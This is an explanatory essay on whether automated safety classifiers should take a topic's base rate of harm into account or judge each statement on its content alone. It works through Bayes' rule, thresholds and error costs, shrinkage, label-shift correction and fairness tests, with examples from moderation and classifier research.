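# Should safety classifiers use topic base rates or judge each statement on its content alone?

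## How a safety classifier decides, and where topic can enter

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores a statement for harm and triggers an action when the score is high enough. The statement may be a post, a comment, a user's request or a model's answer. OpenAI suggests using the results of its moderation models to filter content, send requests for review, or intervene with accounts that submit flagged material. Other operators remove posts or pass a user's request to a less capable model.

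Asking why the measles vaccine contains a live virus is harmless, while asking how to make a flu virus spread faster in order to infect a city is not. Both requests are about virology, a topic that probably attracts more harmful requests than cookery does. Whether a classifier takes that into account hardly matters when the wording is this clear, but it matters a good deal for a question such as which mutations let a virus infect a new host, which a student, a vaccine researcher and an attacker might all ask in the same words.

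The topic base rate is the share of statements on a topic that are actually harmful. A classifier that starts from this rate and then adjusts for what the statement says is using it as a topic prior. A classifier that ignores the base rate and considers only what the statement says is using content-only judgement.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold, the score at which the classifier acts. The Gemini API, which lets outside developers use Google's models, groups scores into four bands of probability (negligible, low, medium and high). Google's *Safety settings* explains that the developer chooses the band at which blocking begins. A lower threshold catches more harmful statements but also blocks more harmless ones.

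The counts below are invented. They describe a classifier at work on 100,000 statements, of which 1 per cent are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 3,960 | 95,040 | 99,000 |
| Total | 4,760 | 95,240 | 100,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless statements that the classifier flags, here 3,960 out of 99,000, or 4 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of harmful statements that it fails to flag, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are harmful, here 800 out of 4,760, or 17 per cent. It is low because harmless statements are so much more common that 4 per cent of them outnumber 80 per cent of the harmful ones. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) points out that accuracy is a poor guide in such cases. This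 classifier is right about 96 per cent of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99 per cent of the time.

The same mistakes can look trivial or serious depending on the measure. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Precision was above 90 per cent on Facebook and above 87 per cent on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 gives about 91 and 92 per cent. These figures cover the work of human reviewers as well as software. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company measures precision by relabelling a sample of the content it acted on. This method cannot measure how much harmful content the company missed.

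Classifiers differ widely in which error they make. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested language models on seven public safety benchmarks, using about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, flagged 85 per cent of the harmless items and missed 8 per cent of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B, of similar size, flagged 10 per cent and missed 54 per cent.

Calibration concerns the score itself. A classifier is calibrated if, among statements scored at 70 per cent, 70 per cent are harmful. Calibration by topic requires this within each topic, and a classifier can have the overall property without it. Suppose that 1,000 posts about a war and 1,000 posts about a sport all score 70 per cent, and that 900 of the war posts and 500 of the sport posts are harmful. Overall the score is exactly right, since 1,400 of the 2,000 are harmful. It is too low for the war and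 too high for the sport. (Where base rates differ, calibration by topic also conflicts with equal error rates across topics.)

In practice, a classifier's scores can be far off. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a language model rated about 142,000 comments for toxicity without training on the task. Where the model's score was 0.97, the human raters' average was 0.49. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were also overconfident. Rescaling each model's scores with one fitted number cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 and changed none of the decisions.

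### What a base rate does to a score

Bayes' rule gives the probability of harm once a classifier has both a base rate and some evidence from the statement. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10 per cent becomes odds of 1 to 9:

odds of harm after the evidence = odds of harm before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a piece of evidence appears in harmful statements than in harmless ones. Suppose the wording of a statement has a likelihood ratio of 20. On a topic with a base rate of 0.1 per cent, the odds of harm before considering the wording are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 999, a probability of about 2 per cent. On a topic with a base rate of 10 per cent, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 20 to 9, a probability of about 69 per cent. So the same wording is almost certainly harmless on the first topic and more likely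 than not harmful on the second. The table above shows a case in between, with a base rate of 1 per cent. A flag there also has a likelihood ratio of 20 (80 per cent divided by 4 per cent), which gives the 17 per cent precision.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to calculate how strong the evidence must be for a flag to be right half the time. The paper is about tools that US courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, but the same algebra applies to safety classifiers. The likelihood ratio must be at least 9 at a base rate of 10 per cent and at least 99 at 1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the same formula gives 999.

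A ratio of 20 is higher than any of the nine general-purpose models achieved in Hu's results. The best, GPT-4.1 mini, flagged harmful items at about 13 times the rate of harmless ones, while Llama-3.1-8B flagged them at about 1.1 times the rate. Some of the benchmarks contain items meant to mislead classifiers, so ordinary traffic may well be easier to classify.

The comparison between the two topics depends on the evidence being equally strong for both, and often it won't be. Talk of making a virus more transmissible would be alarming on a gardening forum, but virologists use such language in harmless work every day. The likelihood ratio is then lower on the riskier topic, which partly offsets the higher base rate.

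### Five places where topic can enter

Topic can affect the outcome through the training data, the score, the threshold, the choice of what gets reviewed, or a rule that covers the whole topic.

Topic can also enter through the training data, without anyone deciding that it should. A classifier learns whatever separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, so if most of the examples that mention a subject are harmful, the mention alone can raise the score. Google warns developers about this effect, mainly for words that name identity groups. The overall proportion of harmful examples matters too. If a classifier was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples and its scores reflected that mix, it would assign a 95 per cent probability of harm to a statement whose evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20. On the topic with a base rate of 0.1 per cent, the correct probability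 is 2 per cent.

An operator can also adjust the score deliberately. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula that converts a probability that is correct at one base rate into the correct probability at another. It divides the odds by the odds at the old base rate and multiplies them by the odds at the new one. The proof assumes that only the base rate has changed, so that harmful statements look the same in both populations and so do harmless ones. A more flexible method learns the corrections from data. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a program at Meta that finds groups of cases in which a model's scores are too high or too low and corrects them. Hundreds of the company's production models use it. The published results concern yes-or-no predictions in general, of which safety classifiers are one possible application.

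Setting a separate threshold for each topic can have exactly the same effect as adjusting the scores. Raising a topic's assumed base rate from 1 to 10 per cent multiplies the odds of harm by 11. A classifier with a 50 per cent threshold then flags the same statements as it would with unadjusted scores and a threshold of about 8 per cent. The Gemini API already allows a different threshold for each kind of harm, such as harassment or hate speech, and the same mechanism would work for topics.

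Neither step makes the classifier better at distinguishing between statements on the same topic. Pollanen proves that rescaling all scores by a single increasing function does not change any likelihood ratio. Shifting all of a topic's scores up or down by the same amount likewise keeps the order of statements within that topic. It only changes how they rank against statements on other topics, so any gain in accuracy has to come from that change.

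A gentler way to use topic is to choose which posts get reviewed. An operator might send every post about a war to a human reviewer or a larger model, which then judges the post by its content. The writer of a harmless post risks a delay, and possibly nothing worse. But reviewers have limited time, so reviewing more posts on one topic leaves less time for the others. Operators can also choose posts by the model's confidence. Hu selected items this way, and when the least confident half went to review, the average error rate on the rest fell from 26 to 15 per cent.

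The bluntest approach is a rule that covers the whole topic. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. The measles question would very likely have been treated the same way as the flu question. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the block, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests. It kept the block on requests it considers dual-use, meaning those whose answers would serve both legitimate work and serious harm. It counts virology, toxicology and molecular design among them.

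### More frequent harm and worse harm

Where the threshold ought to sit depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a statement is harmful, F the cost of a false positive and M the cost of a false negative (a miss), and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting on the statement has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, since acting is a mistake only if the statement is harmless. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to

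p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a miss is four times as bad, it is 20 per cent, and if a miss is 99 times as bad, it is 1 per cent. Elkan derives a more general form of the rule and gives the example of a bank that reasonably refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The rule works well only if p is close to the true probability. Lecture slides from LMU Munich recommend measuring the harm from errors on real data at several thresholds, because the best threshold in practice can differ considerably from the theoretical one.

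A topic can justify a stricter classifier for two reasons, which people often confuse. Harm may be more frequent on that topic, which raises p, or it may be worse, which raises M and so lowers the threshold. With the earlier evidence, which had a likelihood ratio of 20, p is 69 per cent on the topic with the 10 per cent base rate, so a classifier should act even if a miss is no worse than a false positive. On the topic with the 0.1 per cent base rate, p is 2 per cent, so it should act only if a miss is at least 50 times as bad as a false positive.

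People confuse frequency with severity partly because both have much the same effect on the total harm from a classifier's errors. Hu compares moderators by adding false alarms, weighted by the share of harmless content, to misses, weighted by the share of harmful content and by how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. When harmful content is rare, doubling its frequency changes this sum by nearly the same amount as doubling its severity. But frequency is a fact that an operator can measure and that may change next month, while severity is partly a value judgement. Severity can justify a low threshold on a topic where almost everyone is harmless, but it doesn't justify raising the score, because a score that rose with the severity of the possible harm would no longer be a probability.

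Anthropic originally blocked biology because misuse could be catastrophic, and it accepted the high number of false positives it expected. It did not argue that most people asking about biology meant harm. Such a policy can follow from weighing how bad a miss is against how bad a false positive is. To use invented figures, if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, the classifier should block any statement with more than about a 0.01 per cent chance of being harmful. A topic with a base rate of 0.1 per cent is ten times above that threshold, so the classifier should block every statement on it except those with fairly strong signs of being harmless.

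The Gemini API blocks content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. Google gives the example of two sentences, one about a robot that punched someone and another about a robot that slashed someone up. The first might score as more likely to be unsafe, although many readers would find the second more severe. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that score each response for both probability and severity. These filters are off by default on recent models. When a developer turns them on through the API, the standard method blocks a response if either score reaches the chosen level. This differs slightly from the cost rule, under which a severe harm with a negligible probability may not be worth acting on.

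The dispute is mainly about whether a classifier should consider how often statements on a topic are harmful, since someone who rejects topic priors can still accept a lower threshold where harm would be worse. One view is that classifiers should use topic base rates, because ignoring them discards information and causes avoidable mistakes. The opposing view is that classifiers should judge each statement on its content alone, because nobody should lose a post or an answer over what other people say on the same subject. A third view is that classifiers should work in stages, with topic determining how closely a statement is examined and content determining what happens to it.

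## The case for using topic base rates

The basic argument for topic base rates is that a classifier always needs a base rate, so it should use the one that fits the topic. A statement's wording provides a likelihood ratio, which the classifier has to multiply by some starting odds. If an operator leaves the topic out, the classifier uses the average for all traffic or the mix in its training data, either of which will be too high for some topics and too low for others.

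In *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, Efron (2010) describes a friend who was expecting twin boys and asked him how likely they were to be identical. Identical twins are always the same sex and fraternal twins are the same sex half the time, so the fact that both were boys has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of identical twins. Someone who used only this ratio would answer two in three. But only a third of twins are identical, so the prior odds are 1 to 2 and the correct answer is one in two. The correct answer depends on the one-third figure, even though that figure came from other people's twins, most of whom were not both boys.

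### What it costs to leave the topic out

The invented classifier from the earlier table flags 80 per cent of harmful statements and 4 per cent of harmless ones. Suppose it works on two topics with 10,000 statements each, and 10 per cent of the statements are harmful on the first topic and 0.1 per cent on the second. Across both topics, slightly more than half of its flags are right, so an operator who ignores topic and counts both kinds of error equally would act on all of them. If the same operator looked at the topics separately, they would see that flags are right 69 per cent of the time on the first topic and 2 per cent on the second, and would act only on the first.

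| | Act on flags from both topics | Act only on the riskier topic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless statements flagged | 760 | 360 |
| Harmful statements missed | 202 | 210 |
| Total errors | 962 | 570 |

Using the topic cuts the errors by about 40 per cent. It lets eight more harmful statements through and spares 400 harmless ones, all of them on the quieter topic. Topic priors are usually discussed as a way of being stricter, but on subjects where harm is rare they make a classifier more lenient. (The example assumes equally strong evidence on both topics and leaves severity aside.)

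As Pollanen calculated, a flag is right half the time at a base rate of 1 per cent only if the likelihood ratio is at least 99. The general bound covers any level of precision. If π is the base rate and α is the precision the operator wants, then

likelihood ratio ≥ α / (1 − α) × (1 − π) / π

The bound comes from requiring the odds that a flag is right to be at least α / (1 − α), then solving Bayes' rule for the likelihood ratio. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the ratio must be at least 297 for three in four flags to be right, and 891 for nine in ten. At a base rate of 5 per cent, it must be at least 19 for half of flags to be right, 57 for three in four, and 171 for nine in ten.

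The formula holds for any method of flagging, including human judgement. Pollanen estimates that COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess defendants, has a likelihood ratio of 4.3 in Broward County, where the base rate of violent re-arrest was 17.3 per cent. By the formula, about 47 per cent of its flags there would be right. If the base rate were 3 per cent and the likelihood ratio were the same, about 12 per cent of its flags would be right.

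Test results for safety classifiers can mislead in the same way, because in many benchmarks half the items are harmful. With a likelihood ratio of 13, about the best that any general-purpose model reached in Hu's tests, 93 per cent of flags are right when half the items are harmful, 53 per cent when 8 per cent are, and 12 per cent when 1 per cent are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors that predict unethical behaviour, reports precision at a base rate of 8 per cent, the share of real-world queries that earlier studies found to be malicious. No model it tested had an acceptable balance between precision at that rate and the false negative rate. The 8 per cent figure measures malicious queries, so it is a stand-in for the share of cases in which a model behaves badly.

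The bound also limits what a topic prior can justify. If 1 per cent of statements on a topic are harmful, the topic may be ten times as risky as the average one, but 99 of every 100 statements on it are still harmless. An operator who wants most flags to be right therefore cannot act on weak evidence, even after taking the topic into account.

### Borrowing strength from the topic

The second argument concerns noise. Suppose a classifier tries to estimate what share of careful reviewers would call a statement harmful. It reads each statement imperfectly, so some scores come out too high and others too low. An unusually high score is more likely than an ordinary one to contain an upward error, and pulling it towards the average for the topic will usually bring it closer to the truth. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

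best estimate = w × the statement's own score + (1 − w) × the topic mean

The weight w is A / (A + σ²), where A is the variance of the true values among statements on the topic and σ² is the variance of the classifier's errors. A more reliable classifier has a smaller σ², so w is larger and the topic counts for less. The formula is exact if the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions (bell curves).

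Suppose two statements both score 0.50, one on a topic with a mean of 0.10 and the other on a topic with a mean of 0.40. If the two variances are equal, w is one half, and the best estimates are 0.30 for the first statement and 0.45 for the second. With a threshold of 0.40, the classifier would act only on the second. The table also includes a more reliable and a less reliable classifier.

| Variance of the errors | w | Topic mean 0.10 | Topic mean 0.40 |
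|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of A | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Equal to A | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Four times A | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Efron notes that shrinkage halves the total squared error when the variances are equal. The gain gets smaller as the classifier improves, and the topic would not help a classifier that read every statement perfectly. This part of the case may therefore weaken over time as classifiers get better at reading single statements.

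Pulling measurements towards the group average can improve accuracy even without the formula's assumption that the true values follow a bell curve. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published an estimator that calculates from the data how far to pull each measurement. If there are at least four quantities and the measurements have normal errors with the same variance, this method has a lower expected total squared error than leaving the measurements alone, whatever the true values are. Efron calls this result "the single most striking result of post-World War II statistical theory".

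Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested the method on baseball. They took 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and predicted their batting averages for the rest of it. Each prediction combined the player's own record, with a weight of 0.209, and the group average, with a weight of 0.791. Both weights were estimated from the data. On the scale they used, the total squared error was 5.01 for these weighted predictions and 17.56 for predictions from each player's own record alone. The weighted prediction was closer than the player's own record for 15 of the 18 players.

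They also applied a version of the method to rates of the disease toxoplasmosis in 36 cities in El Salvador, some measured more reliably than others. One city's rate was 29 per cent above what its age structure predicted, but with a large margin of error, and the method reduced this to 3.5 per cent. Another city's rate was 21 per cent above, with a small margin of error, and the method reduced it only to 19 per cent. A safety classifier could similarly rely on the topic when a post is short and ambiguous, and hardly at all when it is long and explicit.

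Shrinkage lowers the total error but can raise the error on an atypical case. Roberto Clemente had hit in 40 per cent of his first 45 attempts. His record in other years showed that he was an exceptional hitter, but shrinkage moved his estimate toward the group average, to 29.0 per cent. He hit 34.6 per cent over the rest of the season. Efron and Morris note that with k quantities, the expected squared error on one of them can be as much as k/4 times what it would be without shrinkage. For a topic with 10,000 statements, the maximum is 2,500 times, which could occur only if the other statements were practically all alike.

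They responded by capping how far the method may move any single estimate. In the baseball example, a cap of 0.68 standard deviations cut the worst expected error for a single player from 4.60 times the unshrunken figure to 1.52 times, and kept 80 per cent of the method's reduction in total error. It also put Clemente at 35.1 per cent, very close to what he achieved. But the cap made the estimate for Thurman Munson worse. He had hit only 17.8 per cent early on, through bad luck, and hit 31.6 per cent afterwards, so his estimate needed to move further towards the average than the cap allowed. His error was the largest under every version of the method.

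A safety classifier might cap the topic's effect on a score at 0.10. With equal variances, a mild post that scores 0.05 on a topic with a mean of 0.40 would then rise to 0.15 instead of about 0.23. The statement that scored 0.50 on the topic with a mean of 0.10 would fall to 0.40 instead of 0.30. A cap is a reasonable compromise if the worst treatment of any one writer matters as well as the total, but no theorem determines how tight it should be.

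The choice of comparison group is harder to settle. Efron describes brain scans of twelve children, six of them dyslexic, measured at 15,443 points. When he tested all the points together, 198 differed significantly between the dyslexic children and the others. When he tested the front and back halves separately, he found 281 significant points in the front and none in the back. The dividing line was arbitrary, and Efron offers no rule for choosing between the analyses. Similarly, a question about viral mutations belongs to virology, biology and exam revision, and its prior would depend on which group was used.

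Whether it is legitimate to judge one case by others depends on the field. Efron gives the example of a drug trial in which a double dose clearly works and a single dose narrowly misses statistical significance. The US regulator will not approve the single dose because the double dose works, even though Efron expects that further tests would show the single dose works too. Geneticists, however, do judge one gene by the others. In a prostate cancer study of 6,033 genes, 49 scored above 3, where chance alone would have produced about 8, so roughly one in six of the 49 was a false lead. Had only 10 genes scored above 3, about 81 per cent would have been false leads, and the researchers would not have reported a gene with the same score. A topic prior works like the gene study. But a false lead in genetics wastes some laboratory time, while a false positive from a safety classifier deprives somebody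 of a post or an answer, so the comparison shows that the reasoning is sound but not that it is fair.

### Correcting scores when the mix changes

An operator who accepts these arguments still needs to put the right base rate into the scores. Elkan's formula does this when the operator knows the rate in live traffic, but often nobody has labelled enough of that traffic to know. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), showed how to estimate the rate from the scores themselves:

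1. Assume that the new traffic has the same mix as the training data.
2. Correct every score using the assumed base rate.
3. Average the corrected scores, and take the average as the new assumed rate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the rate stops changing.

Suppose alarming wording appears in 80 per cent of harmful statements and 20 per cent of harmless ones. A classifier that learned from equal numbers of each would score alarming statements at 0.80 and all others at 0.20. The operator then applies it to a topic where 10 per cent of statements are harmful, so 26 per cent contain alarming wording. The average score is 0.36, which becomes the first estimate of the base rate. Correcting the scores for this base rate and averaging again gives 0.27. Another round gives 0.22, and the estimate eventually settles at the true 0.10. An alarming statement then scores 0.31 instead of 0.80.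 This procedure is an example of expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard technique that makes the observed data more probable with each round.

Saerens and colleagues tested the method on three medical data sets. They trained neural networks on equal numbers of cases from two classes and applied them to data with a 20 to 80 split. The table gives the percentage of cases the networks classified correctly.

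| Data set | No correction | Correction with the estimated mix | Correction with the true mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 67.4 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| Breast cancer | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Liver disorders | 68.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |

The method estimated the 20 per cent class at between 18.0 and 24.8 per cent, which was close enough to achieve most of the available gain. On artificial data it worked about as well with 100 new cases as with 1,000, which is encouraging for small topics. When the mix had not changed, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 87.0 to 86.9 per cent, so the paper recommends a statistical test for a change before applying the correction.

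*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes EM as still one of the two dominant methods and proposes an alternative that did better on two sets of images. The results for text are mixed. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested EM on five data sets after changing the mix of classes. EM lowered the calibration error of the model under study on two of them, including HateXplain, a collection of hate speech.

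The method needs scores that are roughly accurate as probabilities and enough new cases to estimate the mix. Like Elkan's formula, it also assumes that only the mix has changed, which is doubtful across topics. If experts in the earlier topic, where 10 per cent of statements are harmful, used alarming words in 40 per cent of their harmless statements instead of 20 per cent, alarming wording would appear in 44 per cent of all statements. The method would attribute the increase to harmful statements and estimate the base rate at 40 per cent, four times the true figure. An alarming statement would then get a score of 0.73, although its real chance of being harmful would be 18 per cent.

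Research offers little help with this problem so far. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that researchers have tested most such methods only where the mix changes and have studied other kinds of change much less. An operator who wants to use topic priors would therefore be wise to label a sample from each topic rather than rely on the scores alone.

### Choosing which errors to make

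The arguments so far depend on treating moderation as a matter of keeping total error low. Douek (2021) argues in *Governing Online Speech* that large platforms have no alternative, though many people would say this is the wrong way to think about speech. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content, not counting spam and fake accounts. Even if 99 per cent of those decisions had been right, more than a million would have been wrong. US constitutional law heavily favours the error of letting harmful speech through over that of suppressing protected speech. Douek thinks platforms cannot do the same, because they have to weigh speech against other interests, and that they should decide openly which errors they prefer and how many they will accept.

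In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. Newspapers reported that its automated systems also blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for medical staff, while some scammers' advertisements stayed up. Douek points out that any rule will produce such mistakes. It is more useful to ask whether Facebook should have accepted losing some volunteers' posts in order to remove most mask advertisements quickly. Her argument applies even to images of child sexual abuse, which almost everyone agrees are harmful. The internet company Cloudflare lets each customer of its detection tool choose how close a match must be, partly because too many false matches could overwhelm the people who investigate them.

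Looking at the whole system can also expose failures that look like bad luck when examined one at a time. In August 2020, Facebook left up a militia's event page that called for people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg called this an operational mistake. It later emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, making up 66 per cent of all reports about events that day.

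Douek's argument removes one objection to topic priors. If every policy wrongs some writers, topic priors can't be ruled out just because they will too, and the choice depends on comparing the errors each policy makes. She cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who defends decisions based on generalisations. Douek does not argue for topic priors herself, and someone could accept everything she says and still want one threshold for all topics. She adds that companies may use the inevitability of error as an excuse for careless enforcement, and that nobody outside can judge which error rates are acceptable until the companies disclose them.

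In *Probably Speech, Maybe Free*, an essay Douek draws on, Ananny (2019) is more suspicious of this way of thinking. He describes probability as a form of power that platforms have an interest in keeping obscure. With enough data, a company can calculate the chance of harm given almost any condition, and Ananny asks which conditions are unacceptable as a basis for governing people. A statement's topic is one condition a company could use, and an accurate base rate for that topic does not settle whether using it is acceptable.

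The published reply to Douek, Klonick's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* in the Harvard Law Review Forum, responds to a later article, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*. In that article, Douek argues that scholars and regulators pay too much attention to individual posts. Klonick objects that the scholarship Douek criticises does not exist in the form she describes. For example, Klonick's own 2018 study of platforms had already reported that algorithms did the vast majority of moderation. Klonick also considers Douek's remedy dangerous, because it would give a government agency authority over the "quality" of moderation without defining the word.

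Klonick agrees that trade-offs are unavoidable and perfection is impossible, so her reply leaves intact the part of Douek's case that supports topic priors. She mainly objects to treating individual decisions and the wider system as alternatives. She argues that individual decisions are part of the system, and that playing them down could undo user protections that took years to win. Her 2018 study also found that human decisions on single posts fed back into the automatic filters and regularly changed them. An operator could use appeals to correct topic priors in the same way. A writer whose post the classifier removed could have it judged on its content, and a run of successful appeals on one topic would suggest that the operator had set that topic's base rate too high.

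## The case for judging each statement on its content alone

According to the content-only view, a classifier that enforces a platform's rule against threats should look only for threats, because the rule does not prohibit discussing a subject on which other people make threats. If two people write equally threatening posts on different subjects, the classifier should not remove one and keep the other because of what strangers have written on those subjects.

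A classifier that judges a statement on its content alone can still use the statement's topic, so it can score a question about growing anthrax faster differently from one about growing yeast faster. It excludes only the topic's base rate. Supporters of this approach can accept that shrinkage toward that rate lowers the total number of errors. They object that it does so by scoring one person partly on other people's conduct, which many would call a failure to treat that person as an individual.

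### Similar statements, similar scores

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this idea into a formal condition. They wanted to prevent discrimination in decisions such as which credit card offers a website shows to which visitors. Their condition, which researchers now call individual fairness, is that similar people should receive similar treatment:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

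Here x and y are two people, and M(x) gives x's chance of each possible outcome. D measures how much their chances differ, and d measures how much the two people differ in ways that matter for the task, from 0 (no difference) to 1. When there are only two outcomes, such as flagging a statement or leaving it alone, D can be the difference between two probabilities. Applied to statements, the condition means that two statements' scores may not differ by more than the statements themselves do, as measured by d.

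"Catholics are ruining this town" and "Muslims are ruining this town" make the same accusation, so suppose that whoever wrote a policy against attacks on religious groups puts the distance between them at 0.02. Suppose also that both score 0.50 on their wording and that the topic means are 0.10 and 0.40, as in the earlier shrinkage example. The scores become 0.30 and 0.45, a difference of 0.15, which is more than seven times what the condition allows. With the threshold from that example, the classifier would remove only the post about Muslims. If the harmless statements "My neighbours are Catholic" and "My neighbours are Muslim" both score 0.05 on their wording, their scores become 0.075 and 0.225, which also differ by 0.15.

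Strictly, the condition limits topic priors but does not ban them. An operator could satisfy it here by capping the topic's effect at 0.01 in either direction, but then the prior would make almost no difference.

Content-only classifiers can also break the condition when they use a threshold. If a classifier removes everything that scores above 0.50, it keeps a statement that scores 0.49 and removes a nearly identical one that scores 0.51. Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by making decisions partly random, so that a small difference between two people produces only a small difference in their chances. Few writers would want chance to decide whether their posts are removed. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, cites a related argument that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age. The condition is therefore easier to apply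 to scores than to removals.

Individual fairness also does not require a classifier to flag the same share of statements on every topic. Dwork and colleagues prove that the flagging rates of two groups can differ by as much as the average distance between their members under the closest possible matching. Suppose that 10 per cent of statements on one topic are harmful and 1 per cent on another, and that the distance between two statements is 1 if only one of them is harmful and 0 otherwise. The closest matching leaves 9 per cent of the first topic's statements, all of them harmful, paired with harmless ones. The first topic's flagging rate may then be up to 9 percentage points higher, solely because of what the statements say.

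The condition also sets only an upper limit on differences in treatment, so a classifier that blocked everything would satisfy it. Fleisher uses a similar case, a college that rejects every applicant, to argue that similar treatment does not guarantee fairness. Anthropic's original block on biology came close to blocking everything within that subject. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) formulates the corresponding lower limit, which requires two scores to differ by at least as much as the two cases do. The content-only view needs both limits, since a classifier that cannot tell harmful statements from harmless ones is not judging content.

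### Swapping the names of groups

Pairs of statements that differ by one word can test a classifier without the difficult task of measuring the distance between any two statements. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) built such a test in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. Their baseline classifier, trained to detect comments rude enough to drive people out of a discussion, gave "Some people are gay" a 98 per cent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 per cent chance.

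The test uses a list of 50 terms for identity groups. It takes a comment that contains one of them, replaces every occurrence with another term from the list, and scores the new version. After repeating this for the other terms, it calculates

gap = average of |score of the comment − score of the swapped version|

The baseline scores the example 0.98 with "gay", 0.02 with "straight", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.46 with "Muslim", so the three swaps change the score by 0.73 on average. A classifier has counterfactual token fairness if no swap changes its score by more than a small amount chosen in advance. In effect, this is individual fairness with the distance between swapped comments set close to zero. (A token is a word or other unit of text.)

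Garg and colleagues trained classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tried three ways of closing the gap. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so the classifier can tell that a comment mentions a group but not which one. Augmentation adds copies of comments with the identity term swapped for another, keeping the original labels. Logit pairing penalises the classifier whenever a comment and its swapped version get different raw scores. They used 35 of the terms in training and held back 12 to test whether the benefit would carry over to new terms. The gaps below are averages for short, harmless comments from a different forum. The logit pairing row is for the largest penalty they tried.

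| Training method | Gap, training terms | Gap, held-back terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness gives both sentences the same score, but at a threshold of 0.50 it flags both, though they are harmless. The baseline flagged only one. Logit pairing gives both a low score, but no method helped much with terms it had not seen in training, so an operator would need a fairly complete list of those terms.

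The methods barely affected overall accuracy. The chance that a random toxic comment scored higher than a random harmless one stayed between 96.2 and 96.4 per cent. But among comments that mention identity groups, the methods that closed the gap caught fewer toxic ones. Logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline caught, and caught 20 that the baseline missed. One of the researchers judged that a swap could change the right answer for 27 of the 83, but the other 56 look like plain errors.

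Swapping one word at a time also produces some odd sentences. In *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, Lohia (2022) gives the example of a statue of Christ in a church becoming a statue of Vishnu in a church. Lohia's method swaps several related words together, so that a Christian who visits church can become a Hindu who visits a temple. It also replaces some descriptive words with their opposites, so "He is a polite white man" becomes "She is a rude black woman" and keeps the original label. Replacing descriptive words this way is unsuitable for a content-only classifier, which should distinguish "polite" from "rude".

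### When equal scores would be wrong

The pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", which Garg and colleagues raise themselves, is the hardest case for their test. People on internet forums often use "gay" as an insult but do not use "straight" that way. A classifier that scored both sentences equally would either miss the insult or flag a remark that insults nobody. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that forcing equal scores can harm the more vulnerable group. "Black power" and "white power" are another example.

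A defender of the content-only view can argue that a statement's content includes its meaning, which depends on how people use the words. A classifier can learn the difference between two parallel sentences only from other people's comments, which seems to count against the view, but learning what a phrase means is different from learning how often people who mention a subject misbehave. A classifier that has learned what both phrases mean will separate the insult "That's so gay" from the statement "Some people are gay", whereas a prior attached to the subject would raise both scores.

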